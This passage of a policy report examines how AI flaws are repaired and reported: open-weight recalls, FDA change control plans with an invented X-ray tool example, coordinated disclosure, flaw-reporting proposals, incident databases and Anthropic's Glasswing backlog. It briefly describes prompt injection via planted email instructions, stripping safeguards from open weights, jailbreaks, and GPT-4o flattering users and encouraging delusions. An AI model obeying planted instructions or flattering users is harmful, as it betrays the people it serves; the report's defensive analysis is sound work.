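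Suppose the software firm behind the insurer's email assistant runs such a model on its own servers, and the developer discovers that a certain phrase makes the model follow instructions in strangers' emails. The developer can remove the file from its website and publish a corrected version, but the firm still has to hear about the problem, then download, test and install the new weights. Other people may have copied the old file to other sites or built modified models from it, and each of those copies and models keeps the weakness until someone fixes or removes it.

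Criminals have no reason to install a developer's correction to an open-weight model. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, describes this as relatively easy (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It adds that the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once a developer releases the weights. It also estimates that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may appear in a downloadable one within a year.

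The AI Office's power to order a recall is much weaker once a developer has published a model's weights, because the office cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. It can make the developer stop distributing the model and warn known users, and law-abiding European companies would probably stop using it. Monitoring is also harder, because the developer has no logs from other people's computers and must rely on public forums, incident databases and users who choose to report problems. The EU code's duty to protect weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them, because anyone can then download them.

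Developers have to take most of the precautions before they publish a model's weights. The EU code suggests that they hold the weights back at first and widen access in stages, using what they learn from monitoring. By running the model on its own servers for a few months, a developer would find some faults while it could still fix them for everyone. Bengio and colleagues recommend retraining a model for harmful purposes before release, to see what others could do with it. They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards.

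Open weights protect users against faults that arrive through a developer's automatic updates. A firm that runs its own copy decides when the model changes, so a developer cannot suddenly make the firm's assistant start flattering people. If the firm installs a bad update itself, it can restore the old file the same day. A careful firm may reasonably prefer this control, but it also means that a faulty model can stay in use for years if a firm neglects to replace it.

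## Medical devices: changes the FDA approves in advance

A company that sells software for reading X-rays in the United States often needs permission to change it, whereas OpenAI needed none to withdraw its GPT-4o update and restore the old version. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a specific version of a medical device, based on tests of that version. The maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

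This is difficult for AI devices because the usual repair is to retrain the model, and retraining can change any of its answers. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a moderate-risk device within 90 days, not counting the time the maker spends answering questions. A maker that retrained its model every quarter would almost always have an application pending. Many makers have frozen their models instead. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms cannot change. But a frozen model can become less accurate, because hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients.

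The FDA can approve changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, along with the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The EU AI Act treats changes planned in advance similarly.

The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The agency published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It issued the current version on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

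### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each change the maker intends and the performance it expects afterwards. In the 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes may improve accuracy, let the device accept new sources of the same kind of input, or adapt it to a group of patients within the population it already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital gets the same version, and whether a person or the software applies the update. The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, but it treats these plans as more complex and suggests limiting what the models may change.

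The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four subjects:

- Data: where new examples come from, who decides the correct answers, and how the maker keeps test cases away from the people training the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change and what triggers the work, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
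- Performance evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- Updating: how the new version reaches hospitals, what the maker tells users, and how it monitors the results.

In the impact assessment, the maker has to weigh the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias. It also has to compare the device after each individual change with the unchanged device, explain how one change affects another, and describe the combined effect of all the changes. OpenAI's combination of changes to GPT-4o shows why the last two requirements matter.

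The guidance is only a recommendation, and a maker can choose to have no plan. But if a maker departs from an authorised plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or get a court order against its sale.

### A tool that misses feeding tubes

Nurses feed some hospital patients through a tube that runs from the nose to the stomach. If the tube ends up in a lung, feeding can be fatal, so staff take an X-ray first. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a tool that checks these X-rays and moves suspected misplacements up the radiologist's queue. The figures below are invented to show how a plan for such a tool might work.

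Suppose the tool detects 92% of misplaced tubes on the X-ray machines its maker tested. If a hospital takes 2,000 of these X-rays a year and 3% of them, or 60, show a misplaced tube, it can expect the tool to miss about five. If the hospital then buys a newer machine whose images have different contrast, and detection falls to 80%, it can expect the tool to miss 12 a year.

Containment comes first and doesn't depend on the plan. The maker can tell hospitals to ignore the tool's results on the new machine, and radiologists can read those X-rays in the usual order. The plan matters for the repair. If the maker listed "retraining on new images" and "adding X-ray machines" among its modifications, it can collect images from the new machine and retrain the model. The protocol might set these pass marks:

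1. On the new machine, the tool detects no more than five percentage points fewer misplaced tubes than the original 92%.
2. On the older machines, it meets the same limit, because retraining for one machine can make a model worse on another.
3. Its share of false alarms rises by no more than two points, since a queue full of false alarms is useless.
4. It meets the limits for children and adults separately.

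The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, four updates that each lowered detection by five percentage points could all pass, taking detection from 92% to 72%.

Passing the first test takes a lot of X-rays. Suppose the maker wants an 80% chance of passing if the updated tool is as good as the original, and only a 2.5% chance if it is five points worse. The factor from the hiring example applies again:

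7.85 × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 231

The maker therefore needs about 231 misplaced tubes X-rayed on the new machine, which means collecting about 7,700 X-rays in total. One hospital would need nearly four years to supply them, and 20 hospitals would need about ten weeks. The plan lets the maker skip the FDA's 90-day review, but collecting the evidence can take much longer than that when the machine is new and few hospitals own one.

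If the update fails, the maker has to record the failure and cannot release the update. The FDA allows another test if the maker finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a batch of corrupted files. This exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, because repeated tests give a worse tool more chances to pass. A tool that is exactly five points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing one test, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

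The FDA sets no point at which a maker must roll back an update that performs badly in use. The 2024 guidance only includes a question about whether the maker will have criteria or a plan for doing so. The maker of the feeding-tube tool could commit to restoring the previous version if detection on any machine fell below 87%, and that commitment would then be binding as part of the authorised plan. A rollback would help hospitals with older machines if the update had made the tool worse for them. On the new machine, it would only restore the version that detects 80%, so the maker would also have to switch the tool off there.

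Some changes need a new application however well they test:

| Change | Covered by the plan? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on images from the new machine, pass every test | Yes | Listed, and made by the agreed method |
| Retrain, but have a different kind of expert decide the correct answers | Probably not | Listed, but made by another method |
| Also detect collapsed lungs, with equal accuracy | No | A new function |
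| Use the tool on patients outside the original population | No | A new use |
| Lower the pass mark from 87% to 85% | No | A change to the plan itself |

For the second row, the FDA gives a similar example in which the maker of ventilator software could not use the method it had promised for establishing correct answers. The agency would require a new application even though the change itself was on the list. For the last row, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that most changes to a plan also need a new application.

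For unforeseen risks, the repairs listed in a plan matter more than the risks listed. The maker only had to foresee that it might need to retrain the model for another machine, not that the contrast problem would occur. The plan would not have helped if retraining could not have fixed the problem. The FDA asks makers how they will respond to previously unknown risks, but it would struggle to authorise a repair that nobody can yet describe.

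### Reporting harm and recalling devices

Device makers must report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. They usually have 30 days after learning of the event, or five working days if the event requires urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. Doctors in their own practices and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a searchable database.

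A recall is a separate procedure, and it often doesn't involve removing the device. If a maker issues a software patch to remove a risk to health, the FDA can count that as a recall, and the maker generally has ten working days to report it. The FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes based on how badly the fault could hurt someone. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one when a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm.

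This system is stronger than most of those covered so far. Reporting is mandatory, both manufacturers and hospitals have duties, and outsiders can read the results. New York City's hiring law, by comparison, does not require anyone to report when an individual applicant is harmed.

### What event reports miss

The system works well when, for example, an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, because this is a single event at a known time and the pump is the obvious thing to check. A nurse notices the empty bag, the hospital keeps the pump, and an engineer finds the broken part.

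The feeding-tube tool's failures are harder to recognize. On the new machine it misses about seven more misplaced tubes a year, or one every seven weeks, probably with a different doctor on duty each time. A radiologist still reads each X-ray, but later than if the tool had flagged it. If a patient is harmed during the delay, staff may blame a busy night. Even at the expected 92% detection rate, the tool misses five misplaced tubes a year, so a single miss does not show that it has malfunctioned.

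Unequal performance is even harder to report. If the tool missed 5% of misplaced tubes in adults and 20% in children, each miss in a child would look like an ordinary miss. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA recognises part of this problem. It asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event, but leaves the method to them.

The database also lacks a denominator, the number of times each device has been used. Ten reports mean something different for a tool that has read 1,000 X-rays than for one that has read a million. Counts of reports or recalls therefore partly reflect how widely a device sells and how closely people watch it. A maker that audits its tool every month will find more to recall than one that never checks. Even an early recall is ambiguous, since it could follow from poor testing before release or from good monitoring afterward.

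Change control plans may make recall counts harder to interpret. Retraining a tool that has fallen below its promised accuracy can count as a recall, while the same kind of update to a tool that already met its specification is an enhancement. A maker could therefore have few recalls because it retrains its tools early and often, or because it never measures their accuracy.

A better method for this tool is to compare its flags with radiologists' final reports, which takes little extra work because radiologists read every X-ray anyway. The hospital would need about 52 misplaced tubes to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 92% to 80%. One hospital would take more than ten months to see that many, but 20 hospitals together would take about two weeks. Amsterdam's welfare office had no such second opinion on the applications its model did not flag. The comparison assumes that radiologists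 judge independently, which becomes doubtful if they start to trust the tool and look less carefully at X-rays it has not flagged.

### Two rounds of questions about monitoring

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The topics listed by Mondaq include performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources, triggers for reassessing a device, and how people and AI work together. Comments closed on 1 December. The FDA said the request did not set new expectations for device makers.

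In August 2026 the FDA asked for input again, this time on generative AI, in a discussion paper that covers risk assessment, testing and monitoring after release (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper and stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA suggests grading devices by how much their output matters to the patient and how independently they act. It also suggests assessing them first on benchmarks and then in clinical use, somewhat as medical schools assess doctors.

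The question most relevant to repairs is about suppliers. A company might build a diagnostic assistant on a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. According to Katten, device makers may need to monitor that model as well as their own. This is hard if the developer doesn't tell them when the model changes. The FDA also asks about master files, which let a supplier give the agency confidential information that device makers can rely on without seeing it. A supplier could use a master file to tell the FDA how a model was built, but someone would still need to warn hospitals about updates.

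The FDA received more than 500 comments, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the commenters included patients, health care providers and device makers. MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA still has time to decide before many patients are affected.

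The FDA has been slower to issue guidance on AI devices that hospitals already use. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their lives. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising that draft is a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, as is drafting guidance on generative AI. If the FDA takes the whole year, the 2025 guidance will have been a draft for 32 months. Makers can already get advance permission to retrain a model, but the FDA is still working out how they should detect that it needs retraining.

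### Could the method work for general-purpose models?

Chatbot developers could adopt parts of this approach. They could set the pass marks for an update before training it, keep test cases away from the training team, and compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one. A pass mark for flattery would have been harder to overrule than the testers' impressions of GPT-4o, but the developer would first have had to think of measuring flattery.

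The list of planned changes is the hardest part of this approach to apply to a general-purpose model. A feeding-tube tool has one job, and a radiologist can check whether it did it correctly. People use a general-purpose model to write code, draft contracts and talk about their marriages, and many of these tasks have no agreed right answer. A single round of training can change the model's behaviour in all of them. The developer could write "further training to improve helpfulness" in its plan, but that would permit almost any change. If it listed changes as specifically as the FDA wants, it would have to apply for a new authorisation every few weeks.

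A longer list of planned changes also means more interactions to check for unwanted effects. Three changes form three pairs, and 50 form 1,225, not counting larger combinations. The FDA recommends short lists partly because it has to review them.

Developers would also have less reason to take part than device makers, who accept a plan's restrictions to avoid filing another application. Developers of general-purpose models have no such application to avoid, because no authority has to approve the models before release. The closest equivalent is the EU code's requirement to finish a new risk assessment before deliberately making a material change to a model. The AI Office could give developers a reason to specify tests by offering to accept a narrow set, agreed in advance, for routine updates.

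The method looks more promising for products built on these models. The software firm behind the insurer's email assistant could agree with its customers that it may retrain the assistant's filter whenever someone reports a new prompt injection attack. Each new filter would have to block the reported attack and reworded versions of it, keep blocking the earlier ones, and let through at least 99.5% of legitimate mail. The firm could then ship a repair the same day without asking every insurer to test it. It would need a new agreement with its customers before letting the assistant approve claims as well as answer emails.

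## Reports of flaws from outside the company

The software firm can retrain its filter against a new attack only if it learns of the attack, and an outsider will often find it first, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak. Over decades, researchers and software companies have developed coordinated disclosure, a way to report such findings without helping criminals. It works much better for some AI flaws than for others.

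### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made file lets an attacker take over any computer that opens it in a popular image viewer. If she publishes this immediately, criminals can use it before anyone has a repair. If she tells only the makers, they may do nothing. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise:

1. She reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers, with instructions for reproducing it.
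2. She sets a deadline, traditionally about 90 days, after which she will publish whether or not they have fixed it.
3. The maintainers release a fix, and users install it.
4. The flaw gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that lets a hospital, a software vendor and a security scanner be sure they mean the same flaw. She publishes the technical details once users have had time to update.

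If the maintainers don't answer a report, the person who sent it can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. A coordinator can also help several affected companies release their fixes at the same time.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif recently used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and that another firm, Wiz, found it independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while companies including Cloudflare prepared protections before the announcement. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from the experience, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Telling a company early lets it protect its customers but also increases the risk of a leak.

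Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter deadlines for fixing flaws that Anthropic reports. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in a coordinator. It will normally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full details. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the deadline remains seven days.

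### Where AI flaws fit badly

The image viewer fails every time it opens the bad file, but an AI system may fail only some of the time. Suppose a researcher finds that the insurer's email assistant obeys a planted instruction in one out of every 50 emails that contain it. An engineer at the software firm who tries it 20 times has about a two-thirds chance of never seeing the failure, and may close the report as a mistake.

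The engineer also needs to know exactly what the researcher tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and where the researcher was, since local law can matter. Most of the 12 reporting systems they compared ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box.

A flaw in a model can affect many products, and competitors' models may share it. Developers rarely pass reports on, so the researcher who finds the flaw has to notify everyone. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

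There may also be no patch. Retraining might cut the planted instruction's success rate from one in 50 to one in 500, but the researcher and the developer could disagree about whether that counts as fixed, and a deadline is of little use if nobody can say what would meet it. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts something as a security vulnerability only if a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, "behavioral flaws". This distinction is sensible because advance warning helps only if the developer can act on it.

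Biased or harmful output may not count as a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with their answers, and directs people who find jailbreaks to a separate email address. Google lists four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme. A rejected applicant who suspects that the insurer's hiring tool favours men has no attack to describe and cannot reproduce the fault from a single rejection.

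Collecting evidence of a flaw can put a researcher at legal risk. If an image generator produces sexual pictures of children, for example, a researcher who saves one as proof may be committing a crime, and few of the 12 systems explain what to do instead.

### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises its three main parts.

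The first is a standard report. It names the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy the flaw breaks. Tags help the recipient decide what to handle first. For faults in a model's output, the report should also state how often the fault appears. If the researcher writes that the assistant obeyed the instruction in 8 of 400 emails, the engineer can work out that about 150 attempts will give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

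The second is legal protection, or "safe harbour". Many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, which testing may require. Under the proposal, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers unless it had evidence that they broke its rules for testing. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should cover account bans. This matters because a researcher who sends an assistant 400 malicious emails looks just like an attacker. But a company's promise binds only that company, so a prosecutor or another company could still act.

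The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would send each report to the relevant developers, hosting services, app makers and agencies, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how companies could subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. The software firm could subscribe to the tag for the model behind its email assistant and hear about a weakness even if the model's developer said nothing. The EU code's incident commitment does not ensure this.

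### Cost, noise and misuse

The centre would need funding and staff who understand subjects as different as malware and employment discrimination. The case for funding it is that the present arrangement also wastes effort, since researchers fill in the same details repeatedly and each developer may investigate the same flaw from scratch. Small companies might benefit least because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, larger organisations can more easily afford to connect their systems to machine-readable reports.

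Sending reports to more companies also increases the total time spent assessing them. If 1,000 reports take half an hour each to assess, one company spends 500 hours on them. If all of them go to 12 companies, the total is 6,000 hours, although the reporters have done no extra work. Standard fields and tags should make each report quicker to assess, but they can't fix a bad report. The centre could save much of that time by checking each report once before forwarding it, but it would need more staff.

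The most serious objection is that a collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals. The 2025 proposal relies on delayed publication to address this. FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built afterwards, goes further by not storing reports centrally. Reporters download their own reports and choose who receives them. This removes the obvious target, but it leaves recipients to work out when many people have reported the same flaw.

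Delaying disclosure works less well when no complete fix is coming, because no later date is clearly safe. But flaws often don't stay secret anyway. Longpre and colleagues note that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because they don't know where else to send them.

### What has been adopted

The standard report has made the most progress. Zhu and colleagues released a working demonstration of FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and covers every kind of flaw, including bias. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. At its release, FLARE-AI could prepare a report and a list of recipients, but delivery was mostly unfinished and worked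 for only a few organisations.

Two efforts by other groups each cover part of what the proposed centre would do. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires independent evaluators to publish a disclosure policy, which is why Transluce has one. Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* that in August 2026 the Linux Foundation introduced SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry.

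Legal protection for researchers is still patchy. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none included a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. They are a somewhat different group from people who test AI models, though many researchers do both. In the same month, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who discover jailbreaks still lacked a safe and reliable way to tell the companies. Both work for organisations that do AI safety research, so they have an interest in better treatment for researchers, but they also know the existing channels from the reporter's side.

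### Which incidents reach the public

Flaw reports are meant to prompt a repair, ideally before anyone is harmed. Public incident collections record what went wrong so that others can learn from it. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage worldwide. Editors can check whether two articles describe the same event, while software can cover far more articles but will misclassify some.

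Both organisations also have reporting forms, each with seven required fields, according to Longpre and colleagues' comparison. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports, which should help employees who fear losing their jobs. The OECD does not accept anonymous reports, but it shares the reports it receives with other organisations.

Because both collections draw heavily on the press, they are likely to overrepresent newsworthy events. Grok's pictures of undressed women were reported around the world within days, while the 51 women who would miss an interview because of the insurer's hiring tool would probably never appear in either collection. Coverage also depends on the language, the country and editors' interest in AI at the time. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering it.

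The software firm can still search the collections for failures it has not tested for, since a single well-documented case is enough to reveal one. It should not use them to decide which failures are most common. Mandatory reports under the EU and state rules could fill some of the gaps, but those go to authorities first, and the public may see little of them.

Classifying these reports is also a problem. In slides for a NIST workshop, Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database sorted cases into accidents, attacks on AI systems, and misuse. If a company has told its model to refuse a request and a user gets around the refusal, McGregor counts the misuse as a security incident. The same harmful answer could therefore be a security incident at one company and ordinary misuse at another that never told its model to refuse.

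### NIST's workshop on AI incidents

That workshop took place on 14 May 2026 and brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST published the results in November as Internal Report 8621, which covers attacks on AI as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The areas it identifies for future work correspond closely to the missing pieces described above:

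- helping model developers prepare for incidents
- monitoring systems and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do

The last item is the problem the insurer and the software firm had with the chatbot's wrong deadline. Practitioners had also told NIST about the need for better monitoring a year earlier, for its AI 800-4 study.

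In a presentation abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services says that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their incident response plans. Another presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a qualifying event, so a company can meet every reporting duty without telling its competitors anything. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, and it can include flaws that have not hurt anyone.

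NIST plans to update Special Publication 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guide from its first edition in 2004 through revisions in 2012 and 2025. The 2025 edition, which is current, ties incident response to the rest of an organisation's cybersecurity work, according to NIST.

NIST's workshop slides divide the work into two parts. The first would update the existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI, and the second would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. EchoLeak belongs in the first part. NIST's examples for the second include a model that encourages users' delusions, as GPT-4o did. A hiring tool that selects too few women fits neither part well, because nobody has attacked it and it threatens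 fairness more than public safety.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and handling incidents in which AI agents go wrong (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

### Could maintainers absorb more reports?

Better reporting channels will produce more reports, and ordinary software already shows what happens when flaws become easy to find. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to search for vulnerabilities in important software. Much of that software is open source, meaning anyone can read and reuse the code, and volunteers often maintain it. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved Anthropic's totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

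| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting.

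The real backlog is probably smaller. Some reports are duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers may reasonably decide that a flaw is too unlikely to matter. Many reports are also recent, and the share patched has doubled.

The security company VulnCheck gives a bleaker count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and considers it partly justified and partly a misreading. The figure of 217 looks too low, because VulnCheck itself found 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish an entry when they release a fix. On either count, most of the reported flaws have no known fix.

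Checking reported flaws is as much of a bottleneck as repairing them. By November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and confirmed 94% of those as real. In October, Anthropic had attributed the bottleneck to a shortage of people to validate findings in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service sends findings directly to maintainers who ask for them, so the maintainers do the checking.

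The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have tried this. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still waiting. These results show how much work the outside firms had been doing in reviewing findings. They don't contradict the 94%, which covers only findings those firms had reviewed, and one project is a poor guide to the rest.

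Anthropic's shorter deadlines will add to the pressure. The company argues that a second model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so the flaw may not stay secret for 90 days, and that AI can now help write the fix. The independent discoveries in PHP support the first argument. The second is weaker because maintainers still have to review, test and release any fix a model drafts. Anthropic also promises to include a patch where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports. These promises should help more than the deadline itself.

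The backlog has led to few known attacks so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws in its list. That is reassuring about known flaws, but the list leaves out flaws that are still secret, which are the ones without a fix.

Companies that develop AI models have far more money than volunteers and could hire people to read reports about their own products, but Anthropic engaged six outside firms and still fell behind on findings from its own models. A coordination centre that accepted reports of any AI flaw from anyone would probably fall behind much sooner. It could start with flaws that affect several companies' products and that at least one of those companies can reduce, such as the planted instruction that works on the insurer's assistant. Software could rerun that attack 150 times in a few minutes. Checking a claim that the hiring tool favours men would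 require the vendor's records on hundreds of applicants, which a centre with no legal powers could only ask for.
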